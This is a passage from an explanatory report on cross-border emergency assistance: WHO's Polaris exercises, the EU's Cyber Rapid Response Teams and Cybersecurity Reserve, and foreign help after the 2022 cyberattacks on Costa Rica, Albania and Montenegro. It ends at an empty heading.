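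WHO first tested the Corps on 3 and 4 April 2025 in a simulation called Exercise Polaris, which involved 17 countries, more than 20 organisations and over 300 people. In the scenario, an expedition found a well-preserved mammoth in the thawing Arctic, and a fictional virus then spread around the world. Participants practised sharing information, calling up extra staff and agreeing on a strategy.

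One modelling example from the exercise shows how quickly a hospital system could need outside help. Each patient infects two others, with eight days between a case and those it causes, and 40% of patients need intensive care. Of 100 intensive care beds, 20 are free. If the outbreak starts with one case and nobody leaves intensive care, the beds run out around day 40. If control measures reduce the number each patient infects to 1.4, the beds last until about day 72.

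The second round, Polaris II, took place on 22 and 23 April 2026. More than 600 experts from 26 countries and areas and 25 partner agencies took part, according to WHO's *Countries showcase global health emergency response and coordination capacities* (2026). On the first day, countries reviewed reports of a fictional outbreak, activated their emergency centres and looked for staff shortages. On the second day, they called up reserves and asked for help from abroad. Organisers used a survey of partner agencies to match these requests with available experts. GOARN and the network of emergency medical teams also took part.

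Officials identified several weaknesses, according to *The Region of the Americas continues to strengthen its pandemic response capacity* (2026), from PAHO, WHO's office for the Americas. Colombia's emergency coordinator saw a need for information systems that can exchange data in time for decisions, and a Paraguayan official called for earlier public warnings and more consistent surveillance in communities. These impressions don't show how long requests for help went unanswered or how many experts the partners failed to supply. WHO has promised an after-action report with recommendations for each country.

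More exercises will follow Polaris, which is now part of a multi-year programme called HorizonX. WHO's *Global Launch of HorizonX* (2026) dates the programme's formal launch to 7 December 2026. In May 2026, WHO's member states and partners launched a strategy to give every country a health workforce ready for emergencies by 2030, according to WHO EMRO's *Building an emergency-ready health workforce by 2030* (2026).

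The first known patient in the DRC's Ebola epidemic fell ill the day after Polaris II ended, and it took weeks to identify the disease. Participants received reports of an outbreak at the start of the exercise, so it could test how they responded to a warning but not whether they would have received one in a real outbreak.

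## The EU's Cyber Rapid Response Teams in Ukraine and Moldova

Unlike a foreign field hospital, which can treat patients in its own tents, a foreign cyber team has to work inside the host's networks, where it may come across passwords and state secrets. The EU's Cyber Rapid Response Teams (CRRTs) are an attempt to make this easier by choosing the experts and agreeing on the rules before anyone asks for help. Since 2022 they have completed at least six missions, half of them in Moldova. Ukraine also asked for a team shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion, but there is no public evidence that one arrived.

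### How the project works

Lithuania proposed the teams in 2017 as a project under PESCO, the EU defence framework. Governments choose which PESCO projects to join, so the teams belong to the participating countries rather than to the EU as a whole. The defence ministers outlined the rules in a *Declaration of Intent* (2018). A team would act only at the invitation of an EU member, an EU institution or a partner country, and only on tasks that all participating governments had agreed on. The experts would come from national CSIRTs, civilian or military, and keep their ordinary jobs while on standby.

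The project still needed a legal basis for sending one country's officers to work on another government's computers. Croatia, Estonia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland and Romania provided it by signing a memorandum of understanding in Zagreb on 4 March 2020, more than a year later than planned. According to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence, the memorandum allows the teams to operate across jurisdictions and defines their legal status, roles and procedures.

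By then a Dutch-led team had spent 2019 on standby, and the first multinational team, led by Lithuania, had taken over. The members declared the project fully operational in May 2021, after testing a team in an exercise. It was the first of PESCO's 60 projects to reach that stage, according to the European Defence Agency's *Activation of first capability developed under PESCO points to strength of cooperation*.

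New countries join by signing a note that binds them to the existing memorandum, but the process can take months. In autumn 2022, Belgium had started the legal procedures and the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence expected Slovenia to join that November, but both countries joined in March 2023. The ministry was also talking to Denmark and the Czech Republic. Denmark has since joined, but the Czech Republic was not on PESCO's 2025 list.

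| Year | Members | Experts in the team |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 6–8 |
| 2022 | 6 | 8–12 |
| 2023 | 8 | 8–12 |
| 2024 | 10 | 16–18 |
| 2025 | 12 | 20–22 |

Between 2020 and 2025, the number of members doubled and the team roughly tripled in size, so the average contribution rose from just over one expert per member to just under two. The rise is partly due to a low starting point, since only four of the six members supplied experts in early 2020. These figures cover all experts on standby, and a mission may use only some of them.

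The experts now serve 12-month rotations, instead of the six months planned in 2018. One country runs operations during each rotation (Romania in 2022, Croatia in 2023), while Lithuania remains responsible for developing the project. A council of all the participating states decides whether to activate a team. If it still follows the declaration's rule that everyone must agree on a task, any of the 12 governments, twice as many as in 2022, can block a mission.

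The main difference from WHO's outbreak network is that members choose the experts before anyone requests help. In *Cybersecurity Support Deployments*, a study of 16 cases in which governments sent cyber help abroad, Schuetze and Daukšienė (2023) explain that each member names people with particular skills before a rotation begins, so that the team can handle many kinds of incident. Choosing early also gives the experts time to get to know each other. The study quotes a Canadian general, Dave Yarker, who said that people in cybersecurity hardly believe anyone's credentials until they have seen that person work. Joint exercises let the experts watch each other work before they have to rely on the team in a foreign network.

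Equipment has been harder to share. The members wanted a common toolkit to detect, identify and limit attacks, which would save a team from eight countries from having to combine eight sets of software. It isn't clear whether they have one. In February 2022, the European Defence Agency described the teams as already equipped with common toolkits. PESCO's 2024 leaflet said the unified version was in its final phase of development. The 2025 edition says only that development has started and that the teams use tools owned by the member states, which suggests that experts still bring their own countries' tools.

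### Ukraine in February 2022

The difference between activation and deployment matters in the Ukrainian case. The council activates the team by deciding to use it in response to a request. Deployment begins when experts travel or start working remotely on the host's systems.

Several cyber incidents hit Ukrainian government services in January and February 2022. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, wrote to EU leaders that the country would welcome experts in Kyiv to look for weaknesses in its most important networks. He also asked for equipment and software. Ukraine was therefore asking mainly for a vulnerability assessment, although newspapers described the mission as a fight against Russian hackers.

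On 22 February, two days before the invasion, the council confirmed that it would activate the teams. All six members took part in the decision. They had not yet decided how many experts to send or what skills were needed, and Lithuania's deputy defence minister, Margiris Abukevičius, said only that they were "considering" a deployment, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence. C4ISRNET ran the headline *European Union cyber defense team deploys to aid Ukraine*, although a Lithuanian official told its reporters that the governments were still weighing on-site and remote support.

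Russia invaded on 24 February. The experts had been due to arrive around then, but the members postponed the trip. A spokesperson for the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence told Tech Monitor that the team would help remotely instead. The ministry itself was more cautious, announcing that the council was assessing options for support.

The activation should not be counted as a completed mission, because no published account describes CRRT experts arriving in Ukraine or what the team did remotely. Some work may have been kept secret for good reasons. Lithuania was also helping Ukraine directly, so its experts could have contributed without acting as part of the EU team.

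PESCO's 2024 leaflet lists Ukraine among the project's achievements because the team was ready to deploy in less than 24 hours, but the 2025 edition leaves Ukraine out. If the 24-hour figure is right, it is impressive for a team drawn from six countries, but it covers only mobilisation. Ukraine had already issued an invitation and the members had agreed to respond. The team then lost physical access because Kyiv was under attack.

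Even a team that landed within a day of activation would have had about one day to work before the invasion. A vulnerability assessment is poorly suited to such a deadline, since someone has to fix the weaknesses after the team finds them. Schuetze and Daukšienė cite a *Financial Times* report that engineers installed software from the American company Fortinet on Ukrainian police servers within eight hours of a request. Installing one product to stop one kind of attack is much easier than surveying a government's networks, but the case suggests that a narrow remote request can succeed when there is no time for a team to visit.

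### Three missions in Moldova

The teams had more time in Moldova than in Ukraine. In autumn 2022 the members met in Vilnius and endorsed a plan to support Moldova, and the experts carried out a vulnerability assessment that November. Some travelled to Moldova and others joined online, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence. Schuetze and Daukšienė list eight countries that agreed to help, including Belgium and Slovenia, which had not yet formally joined the project. In its account, the ministry does not identify which systems the experts examined or which Moldovan office asked for help.

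Even less is public about the second mission. PESCO lists another vulnerability assessment in May 2024 but gives no details. The October 2024 mission was therefore the third in Moldova, as the broadcaster LRT (2025) also counted.

The October mission is the best documented. Moldova's Information Technology and Cyber Security Service requested it ahead of a presidential election and a referendum on adding the goal of EU membership to the constitution, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence. Belgium, the Netherlands, Croatia, Romania, Poland, Austria, Latvia and Lithuania sent experts to the capital, Chisinau, where they worked in two teams with different tasks.

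The experts first had to learn how the government's systems fitted together. With Moldovan colleagues, they then checked hardware and ran penetration tests on several government services. In a penetration test, experts try to break into a system with its owner's permission to find out whether an attacker could. The ministry's account does not name the services they tested or mention the weaknesses they found.

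During the vote on 20 October, the team monitored networks for signs of an attack and, according to PESCO, watched critical systems. There is no public list of any attacks it detected or stopped, so it is unclear how much activity it had to deal with. The mission ended with the first round, two weeks before the presidential runoff.

Repeated missions can be a sign of trust, or of a host that still lacks the skills to do the work itself. Schuetze and Daukšienė illustrate the problem with a hypothetical case in which one state assesses another's systems before an election and hands over its findings. The host can then repair the weaknesses, but it has not learned to find the next ones unless the agreement included training. In Moldova, local staff worked alongside the visitors and probably learned something. Neither PESCO nor the Lithuanian ministry has reported whether the local staff could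 now run such an assessment alone.

### Missions elsewhere

In March 2023 a team assessed the networks of the EU's military training mission in Mozambique. This was its first work for an EU mission abroad, and consent was presumably simpler because the EU was both providing and receiving the help.

Lithuania itself hosted the next mission, during the European Parliament elections of June 2024. L24's *Cyber Rapid Response Team assisted in keeping Lithuania's cyberspace safe* reports that seven experts from five countries searched for intruders, analysed weaknesses and stood ready to respond to an attack. The members also used the mission to test their procedure for requesting support, though the test was easy because Lithuania had designed the project and already knew everyone involved.

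| Completed mission | Who went | Published account of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Moldova, November 2022 | Experts on site and online | Vulnerability assessment |
| EU training mission in Mozambique, March 2023 | No number given | Vulnerability assessment |
| Moldova, May 2024 | No number given | Vulnerability assessment |
| Lithuania, June 2024 | 7 experts from 5 countries | Search for intruders, vulnerability analysis and standby |
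| Moldova, October 2024 | Two teams from 8 countries | Tests of government services and monitoring during the vote |
| Armenia, June 2026 | Teams from 8 countries | Work on government networks and monitoring during the vote |

There is no public record of a CRRT mission in 2025. When Moldova held parliamentary elections that September, the EU instead sent help from its reserve of paid private responders. PESCO listed 2025 as the CRRT project's completion year, which worried some of the project's supporters. In June, the Dutch members of parliament Paternotte and Van Campen asked their government to press for expanding the teams into a full European cyber capability (*Motie van de leden Paternotte en Van Campen*, 2025).

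The teams deployed again a year later, for Armenia's parliamentary election of June 2026. Armenia's Information Security Agency had asked for support, and eight countries sent experts to Yerevan. Latvia's contingent came from its civilian CSIRT and a National Guard battalion, the mix of civilians and soldiers that the founders had wanted. The mission ended on 10 June and was the largest so far, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *EU Cyber Rapid Response Team concludes deployment in support of the Republic* (2026).

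The Latvian statement has the same structure as the Lithuanian one about Moldova in 2024, and several sentences are almost identical. Both say that the teams familiarised themselves with the IT infrastructure and worked with local counterparts, and both end by praising European solidarity. They establish who took part but include almost nothing about results.

### Prevention and emergencies

All six completed missions were assessments or election support, which governments can schedule weeks or months ahead. None was a publicly documented response to an attack under way. The missions are therefore good evidence that several countries can assemble a team and get permission to work in sensitive networks, but weak evidence of how fast they could do so in an emergency. The ministries' announcements also leave out the dates of the requests, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the experts took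 to start work.

PESCO does claim some success in emergencies, but the claim is too vague to be strong evidence. The 2024 leaflet lists a successful reaction to a cyber incident among its "criteria for success". The 2025 edition gives nearly the same list under the heading "deliverables achieved", but PESCO does not identify an incident. It may have been secret, or a small incident that the team dealt with during an election.

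The participants can reasonably count prevention as a success. Fixing a weakness before an election is better than dealing with an intrusion on election day. Lithuanian officials also hoped that a visible team would discourage attackers. After the June 2024 mission, Deputy Defence Minister Greta Monika Tučkutė called it a signal to hostile groups not to test Lithuania's or the EU's resilience. Preventive missions may also speed up a later emergency response, because the experts have already met the local staff and know their systems. Schuetze and Daukšienė found that personal relationships formed on a mission can lead to further deployments.

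An election that passes without a successful cyberattack is very weak evidence that the response team helped. Attackers may have stayed away because of the team, failed because someone had fixed the weaknesses, or never planned an attack. Deterrence is especially hard to demonstrate because governments usually reveal the details of a mission only after it ends. A team cannot deter attackers who don't know about it, although a reputation from earlier missions might have some effect.

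This secrecy has a practical purpose. As Schuetze and Daukšienė point out, attackers who learn that experts are searching a network can remove their tools or hide them better. They can also watch the team and learn its methods. A list of unrepaired weaknesses would be dangerous at any time. But these reasons do not justify withholding every result for years. The members could publish the number of serious weaknesses found and the share repaired within, say, six months, without identifying the systems.

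Moldova would be a good place to start evaluating the teams' work, because they have assessed the country more than once. If they examined any of the same systems in 2022 and 2024, they could check whether the earlier weaknesses were gone. This would be much better evidence of the work's value than the number of countries that sent experts, though it would not show how many attacks the work prevented. For emergencies, the members would also need to record when a request arrived, when the council approved it and when the first expert began useful work. They could test these response times with an unannounced exercise instead of waiting for a real attack.

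### Hybrid rapid response teams

The EU also has similarly named hybrid rapid response teams, which advise governments on hostile campaigns that combine methods such as disinformation, cyberattacks and election interference. The EU added these teams to its tools in May 2024, and they draw on civilian and military experts from member states and EU bodies. They may advise on cybersecurity, but they mainly work with officials and crisis plans rather than inside networks.

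Sharipzhan (2025) reported in *EU Monitoring Threats To Moldova's Elections Amid Alleged Russian Plot To Train* that the first EU Hybrid Rapid Response Team went to Moldova. *Final report of the EU Hybrid Rapid Response Team* (2025), an entry in the Austrian Parliament's register of EU documents, dates the deployment to 28 April–9 May 2025, more than four months before the parliamentary election. In the week of the vote, Sharipzhan described an alleged Russian plot to train Moldovans in Serbia to cause unrest, a threat that a penetration test would not have uncovered. The authorities had detained 74 people.

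Armenia received help from both a hybrid team and a cyber team in 2026. The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, announced the hybrid team on 16 March after a request from the Armenian government, according to Kyiv Post's *EU to Send Hybrid Rapid Response Team to Armenia Ahead of Elections*. An EU document seen by RFE/RL's Armenian Service provided for 9 to 14 experts to visit for 10 to 15 working days in late March and early April. They were to advise the offices of the prime minister and the Security Council on crisis management and assist the election commission, the interior ministry and the tax authorities. The cyber team worked on government networks later, around the June vote.

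## The EU Cybersecurity Reserve and its private responders

While the state-lent teams have mostly done preventive work, the EU Cybersecurity Reserve is mainly for responding to attacks that have already happened. Its responders work for private companies that the EU contracts in advance. The European Union's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025), a regulation in force since February 2025, created the reserve. The European Commission has overall responsibility for it but has entrusted its daily operation to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to the Commission's *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025).

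ENISA had already hired companies to help member states prepare for and respond to attacks under an earlier programme, the Cybersecurity Support Action. Some of its newer contracts cover both that programme and the Reserve, so outsiders can't always tell which one a company is working for.

### How a request works

In an EU country, only the national CSIRT or cyber crisis authority may ask the reserve for help, so a hospital or power company under attack cannot do so directly. The request goes through the country's single point of contact. CERT-EU, which handles incidents for EU institutions, makes requests on their behalf. Each approved non-EU country names one authority to send its requests.

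Under the Cyber Solidarity Act, the incident must be at least "significant", and an affected organisation in a member state must belong to a critical sector such as energy or health. The authority must already have done what it can to limit the damage with its own resources. Its request has to cover:

- the organisation affected, the likely impact and the risk that the incident will spread to other countries
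- the service it wants, how it plans to use it and roughly how much it needs
- the measures it has already taken
- any other help available to the affected organisation

ENISA assesses requests from member states and CERT-EU, and must answer within 48 hours. The Commission assesses requests from non-EU countries. It must immediately inform the Council, which represents the member states' governments, but its only deadline for an answer is "without undue delay".

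The 48-hour limit applies only to ENISA's reply to a request. The act requires only that companies can provide the service "within a short timeframe", so any firmer deadline has to come from their contracts. If ENISA took the full 48 hours, the company needed a day to assemble its staff and the host needed another day to arrange access, help would begin four days after the request. Ransomware can lock a network overnight, so responders starting that late would be more useful for finding remaining intruders and restoring systems than for preventing the initial damage.

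If several requests arrive at once, ENISA and the Commission compare the severity of the incidents, the importance of the affected organisations, the likely impact, the risk of spread and each country's own efforts. The act gives these criteria no numerical weights. Member states take priority only when requests are otherwise equal, so a severe attack on Moldova's power grid could outrank a lesser one on a company in Germany.

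The company and the requesting authority must also sign an agreement that covers liability, based on an ENISA template, and the affected organisation can be a party to it. Within two months after the support ends, the authority must report on the service, its results and the lessons learned. Member states send this report to the Commission, ENISA and the EU's networks of CSIRTs and cyber crisis officials. Non-EU countries send it to the Commission, which informs the Council. The act doesn't require anyone to publish these reports.

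### The budget and unused hours

The reserve has €36 million for 2025–2027, and the end date can be extended, according to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025). That is €12 million a year, a large sum for ENISA, which committed €26.7 million from its own budget in 2025, according to its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026). But divided equally among the 27 member states, it is only about €444,000 each per year, with nothing left for EU institutions or non-EU countries.

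In March 2026, ENISA signed framework contracts for Poland with a combined ceiling of €900,000 (ENISA, 2026). They run for 16 months, can be renewed twice, and cover both the reserve and the older programme. Another ENISA call offered three companies up to €18 million over four years to serve nine member states. ENISA may spend much less than these maximums.

Companies can commit a set amount of time to the reserve in advance. They convert any time not used on incidents into related services such as training or exercises, on terms they set out in their bids. Unspent money in the reserve's budget also carries over to the next year, an exception to the EU's normal budget rules.

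Converting unused response days into training stops the EU from paying experts to sit idle, but the timing requires some judgement. Days used for a training course in October are no longer available for an attack in December. Waiting until the last weeks of a contract preserves more emergency capacity but could leave too little time for useful training.

### How companies qualify

A company must show that it has competent staff, suitable equipment, secure systems of its own and experience with similar customers. It must also be able to work in the languages the host country requires. In 2025 ENISA began drafting a certification scheme for such companies. Once a scheme applies, companies will have two years to obtain a certificate.

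Ownership is the strictest test. According to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, the agency checks whether a company is controlled, directly or indirectly, by EU member states or their nationals, or from certain other eligible countries. An American-controlled company such as Fortinet would normally fail even if it had an office in the EU. The act allows exceptions for foreign-controlled companies established in the EU only if the reserve would otherwise be at real risk of lacking necessary skills or capacity, and the security risk is proportionate to the benefit.

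The rules on where staff work are looser. The act does not generally require companies to do the work inside the EU, but ENISA can require it on public security grounds. A country can also demand security clearances, at least for the staff who will be deployed.

Companies must protect evidence, findings and reports, and their relevant subcontractors must follow the same confidentiality rules. Unisystems Luxembourg, for example, one of the winning bidders in Poland, planned to subcontract 20% of its contract.

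The provisions on conflicts of interest are less thorough. When it bids, a company must prove that its governing structure is transparent and unlikely to compromise its impartiality. But a company that meets this requirement could still have a conflict of interest in a particular incident, for example if it sold the victim the firewall that failed. The act has no separate check for such conflicts when an incident occurs, so ENISA or the requesting authority would have to address them in the contract.

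### How Moldova and Ukraine gained access

A non-EU country can use the reserve only if its agreement with the EU to take part in the Digital Europe Programme, which funds the reserve, specifically includes access to it. The country then tells the Commission how well it is prepared for cyber incidents. At least once a year, the Commission checks whether the country is following the agreement, whether it has prepared adequately and whether helping it fits EU foreign and security policy. If so, the Commission proposes access, and the Council decides, normally within eight weeks.

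The Council approves a country's access for at most one year, and can renew the approval. It can withdraw approval at any time on a proposal from the Commission, or on a member state's initiative if relations with the country have changed significantly. This gives the EU political control over where its contractors go, but the country could lose access during a diplomatic dispute, even if its networks were under attack.

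Moldova was the first country for which the Council authorised support from the Reserve, through *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1458* (2025) on 14 July 2025, although the Commission has since dated Moldova's inclusion to 2024. The Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2026) on Moldova, made in June 2026, would extend access for another year from 15 July.

Ukraine joined the Digital Europe Programme in 2022. The Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2026) on Ukraine, dated 18 May, mentions cyberattacks on the railway and state registries and provides for one year of support. The Council approved Ukraine's access to the Reserve on 15 June, according to the Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026). Four weeks from proposal to approval is quick for an EU decision, but it would be too slow for a country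 that applied only after an attack had begun.

Approval also doesn't guarantee that a company is ready to provide help. ENISA had held an urgent tender for services to Moldova and Ukraine, because normal procurement takes about eight months and may have to start again if bidders fail the ownership check. It also cited Moldova's September 2025 elections and the sudden withdrawal of existing support for Ukraine. The Ukrainian part was worth an estimated €250,000 and attracted four bids, but ENISA (2026) closed it without choosing a winner. It published this result on 19 June, four days after the Council's approval, and gave the reason only as "other".

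ENISA may have another contract it can use for Ukraine. In May it told Agence Europe it would be ready to deploy the reserve there as soon as the country became eligible (Pisonero Hernández, *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*).

### Use of the reserve so far

Several reports say the EU deployed the reserve to Moldova around the September 2025 election, but no incident is publicly known in which its responders took part. *Despite Russian influence, Moldova votes Pro-EU, highlighting future election risks* (Paganini, 2025) called this the reserve's first use. *How the EU Rewrote its Cyber Diplomacy Playbook in Moldova's 2025 Elections* (Pup) says the deployment followed a request from the Moldovan government and helped protect critical infrastructure.

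Before the vote, attackers targeted a weakness in the Central Electoral Commission's systems, which officials later said they had fixed. On election day, attackers flooded a web-hosting platform with traffic, and the authorities blocked the whole platform, taking about 4,000 websites offline. Neither Paganini nor Pup links the reserve's responders to either attack.

ENISA's *Annual List of Contractors 2025* (2026) records €115,300 for the Spanish company GMV to support cybersecurity services to Moldova. At an assumed rate of €1,000 a day, that would buy about 115 days of expert work. The urgent tender covered both preparation and incident response, so the contract doesn't show whether GMV's staff responded to an incident or spent the entire time looking for weaknesses.

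There may have been other uses inside the EU, but ENISA told Agence Europe that it could not disclose the reserve's services or users. ENISA's management board mentioned a "significant number of services delivered in 2025" while discussing the transition from the older programme, so the phrase is not evidence of emergency deployments by the reserve. The Commission must evaluate the reserve's use and effectiveness by 5 February 2027, which could provide the first proper figures.

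### The case for hiring companies

Companies can supply more people than governments are likely to lend. Infosecurity Magazine's *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Organizations in Case of Cyber-Attacks* reports 47 approved providers. The EU's cyber team of experts lent by governments had 20 to 22 people on standby in 2025. Nobody has published how many responders the 47 companies must keep available, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the companies' potential pool is clearly much larger.

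Hiring companies should also be faster than sending the state-lent team, because ENISA can approve a member state's request itself, while the team needs a decision by the council of its 12 governments. A contract can also oblige a company to respond. The Next Web's *Ukraine gains access to EU emergency cyber response for major attacks* sensibly treats speed of activation as the real test, but there are no public figures on that speed yet.

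The best argument for using private responders may be that they get much more practice than many national CSIRTs. A company that investigates break-ins for customers every week sees new attack methods as they appear. Ukraine is an exception, since years of Russian attacks have given its own responders extensive experience. Natalia Tkachuk, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, hopes that Ukrainian companies will eventually join the reserve as providers, according to The Record's *EU grants Ukraine access to cybersecurity reserve for major attacks*.

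### The case against

Governments that can hire experts may put off training their own. The rules reduce this risk somewhat by requiring a country to use its own resources first and a non-EU country to show each year that it is prepared. Converted hours can also be used for training. Still, a contractor leaves with much of what it has learned about the host's systems, and the host may need to hire the same company next time.

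Private responders also have commercial interests. They may recommend their employer's products or avoid blaming a supplier their employer does business with. This conflict would be worse under a contract with an AI company whose own model had caused the incident. Experts lent by states have divided loyalties too, since their governments may want intelligence about the host's networks, and the host can replace a company more easily than a neighbouring country.

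Large attacks cause the hardest problem, because many governments could want the same companies at once. ENISA's 2025 contracts suggest this is likely. The agency bought cybersecurity services for 23 member states under a 2024 framework that predates the reserve, and four companies served 13 of those states.

| Company | Member states served | Contract value in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus Protect | Austria, France, Germany, Luxembourg | about €1.17 million |
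| Unisystems Luxembourg | Czech Republic, Estonia, Slovakia | about €1.50 million |
| S2 Grupo | Ireland, Portugal, Spain | about €0.53 million |
| Reversec Finland | Denmark, Finland, Sweden | about €0.71 million |

If the reserve relies on the same companies in the same way, an attack on the Czech Republic, Estonia and Slovakia would lead all three governments to ask Unisystems for help. The company also ranked second in the Polish tender, so Poland might turn to it if the first choice were busy, and its private customers would be asking for help too.

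ENISA can rank the governments' requests, but ranking them doesn't create more responders. The remedy is to reserve separate staff for each country and check that no company has promised the same person twice. The act permits these commitments but does not require them. Separate staff would cost more, and part of the €36 million would pay for people whom most countries would not need in a given year. ENISA could test the arrangement cheaply by asking all the providers, without warning, on the same morning, how many responders they could send by the next day.

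## Foreign help after the 2022 cyberattacks on Costa Rica, Albania and Montenegro

Within five months in 2022, cyberattacks disabled parts of the governments of Costa Rica, Albania and Montenegro. The EU's reserve did not yet exist, and help came from individual governments and companies, mostly ones the three countries already knew.

### Costa Rica

Conti, a criminal group probably based in Russia, got into Costa Rican government systems on 11 April 2022. It used ransomware, which encrypts files so that their owner can't open them, and demanded $10 million not to publish data it had stolen from the Finance Ministry. The science and technology ministry, which led the national response, learned of the attack only on 17 April, from a post by Conti on the dark web, when the Finance Ministry had already been dealing with it for days. Lostri and Wood (2023), in *The Role of International Assistance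 in Cyber Incident Response*, interviewed Jorge Mora Flores, the science ministry's director for digital governance at the time, who blamed weak incident-reporting rules for the delay. Poor communication also left other agencies little time to protect themselves.

The attack on Costa Rica affected 27 public bodies, nine of them severely. The online tax service and the customs system went down. Estimates of losses from delayed trade range from $38 million a day to $125 million over two days.

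Costa Rica's science ministry quickly contacted Spain, Israel and the United States. Spain, which had a cooperation agreement with Costa Rica, donated 100,000 licences for a tool that blocks ransomware and sent a technical team from its government CSIRT. Israel supplied intelligence, and Microsoft and Cisco provided free tools. The United States offered technical support and a reward of up to $10 million for information on Conti's leaders. According to an Associated Press report in the NZ Herald, the technical support came through an existing information-sharing programme run by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. Costa Rica set up its own technical team to plan the response and manage the help.

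Officials thought they had stopped the ransomware from spreading by 8 May, when President Rodrigo Chaves took office. He declared a national emergency, which released emergency funds, and said Costa Rica was in a "state of war", according to *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)* by CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia.

On 31 May, Hive, a group that shared some members with Conti, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals. It used login details that criminals had stolen earlier, and local reports said it hit 759 of the fund's 1,500 servers. Mora Flores thought the change of government had given the attackers an opening because the new administration did not keep the response teams together, though he had worked on the first response and was not a neutral judge. Still, the stolen login details worked weeks after foreign experts had started helping,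 which suggests someone should have been responsible for replacing them.

By June 2022 the government had spent more than $24 million on the response, of which the social security fund spent about $18 million. Digital services at the fund and the Finance Ministry were down for over two months, and the infrastructure was still not fully restored eight months after the attack.

### Albania

The attack on Albania on 15 July 2022 was meant to wipe the government's systems, though it looked like ransomware at first. The authorities isolated those systems and shut down public websites, according to the Associated Press' *Cyberattack blocks Albania's public online services* (2022).

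Before the July attack, Albania had agreed to hire an American security firm in response to a December 2021 leak of personal data on 637,138 citizens, as bne IntelliNews' *Albania hires Jones International to boost cybersecurity after data leak* reported. Shortly after the attack, the government engaged Microsoft's incident response team to lead the investigation. The FBI joined within two weeks. By 7 September, US officials had been in Albania for weeks, helping with the investigation and recovery, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on Iran's Cyberattack against Albania* (2022).

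Microsoft (2022) estimated that the attackers first got in around May 2021 and later copied government emails. Detection alone therefore took about 14 months.

It is unclear exactly how long Albania's recovery took. Microsoft's *Government of Albania recovers from cyberattack in three days* (2023), an advertisement for its services, quotes Mirlinda Karçanaj, head of the agency that runs the government's systems. But two weeks after the attack, she said 23 of 1,225 online services were still down, according to Periskopi's *The cyberattack in Albania, including the FBI*. Both accounts could be true if the main systems came back in three days and minor services took longer.

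The White House said the attack had destroyed government data, while the Albanian Government said nothing had been irreversibly wiped. Both could be true if the government had backups.

A second attack in September hit the system that Albania's border police use to check passports. The US military then sent about two dozen cyber specialists for three months, according to The Record's *Iran-linked incidents spurred Cyber Command to send 'hunt forward' team to Albania* (2023).

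### Montenegro

In Montenegro, the attack began around 20 August 2022. Stojanovic reported in *Montenegro wrestles with massive cyberattack, Russia blamed* that officials unplugged the computers at government headquarters and that the state's main websites went down. The attackers infected 17 information systems in 10 institutions and directly affected 150 computers, according to Dissent (2024) in *Montenegro Launches New Open Data Portal after Cyberattack*.

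The effect on utilities is less certain. The Record's *FBI and French officials arrive in Montenegro to investigate ransomware attack* (2022) described water and electricity systems as crippled, but Stojanovic wrote only that they were at high risk. Stojanovic's account better fits the known infections, which were all in government institutions.

France announced on 27 August that it had accepted a request for help, according to Beta Briefing's *France Will Help Montenegro against Cyber Attacks* (2022). It offered the help of its national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, in detecting, analysing and repairing the problem. The FBI's Cyber Action Team, which travels to complex incidents, was in Montenegro by 1 September.

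A third team came from the Maine National Guard, which has been Montenegro's partner in a US military programme since 2006. DVIDS, a US military news service, reports that 18 soldiers and airmen arrived a week after the call for help. The U.S. Army's *Guard Vice Chief Emphasizes Cyber Readiness During Maine Visit* reports that 20 arrived within two weeks. Some had worked in Montenegro before. They were sent to advise and to help recover important systems, so they may have done operational work.

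The attack on Montenegro lasted more than 20 days, according to *Guardsmen, Montenegro, North Macedonia Strengthen Cyber Capabilities at Immediate Response 25* (Bodine and Kennedy, 2025). Montenegro did not replace its damaged open data portal until September 2024. A data portal is not an urgent service, so the two-year wait probably reflects money and priorities more than the quality of the foreign help.

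An estimate of the total cost to Montenegro, like the one for Costa Rica, is hard to find. The press reported a $10 million ransom demand, but officials told the Associated Press that they had received none. Montenegro's public administration minister, Marash Dukaj, gave the same figure for what the attackers had supposedly paid for their tools.

### How hunt forward operations work

The military mission to Albania was a "hunt forward" operation, in which US Cyber Command specialists search a partner's networks for intruders at the partner's invitation. The host chooses the networks and provides access. American and local staff sit side by side and look for malicious activity that ordinary security tools have missed. The visitors hand over their findings but don't remove the intruders, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *Committed Partners in Cyberspace* (2023).

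The host gets a second opinion from people who see many state-sponsored attacks. Karçanaj said the mission reassured Albania that it had responded correctly. The benefit is modest, and the claim comes from an official quoted in a Cyber Command press release, but the reassurance could matter a lot to an agency that had overlooked intruders for more than a year.

The visiting teams learn how an adversary works before it uses the same methods against the United States. With the host's permission, they take this information home and share it with other agencies and companies. Security firms can use new malware samples to write software that detects the malware, as a Cyber Command official explained in GovCIO Media's *CYBERCOM Takes Offensive Stance on Cyber Readiness with Hunt Forward Operations*. Countries that never hosted a team can also benefit when the samples become public.

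A government might still have good reasons to refuse. Cyber Command carries out attacks as well as defensive missions, and its commander also runs the National Security Agency, a US intelligence service. Cyber Command took part in US military operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). A host can limit the visitors to certain networks, but a host that needs help finding intruders may also struggle to check what a more skilled visitor copies.

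Disclosing the findings can also be awkward for the host country. In April 2025 Dan Caine, then nominee for the top US military post, said that hunt forward missions had found Chinese malware in Latin American countries, according to DefenseScoop. A government that depends on trade with China may not want an American general to announce this, even if he doesn't name the country. The host could negotiate in advance what may be published, along with the other secrecy terms.

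### Naming the attacker

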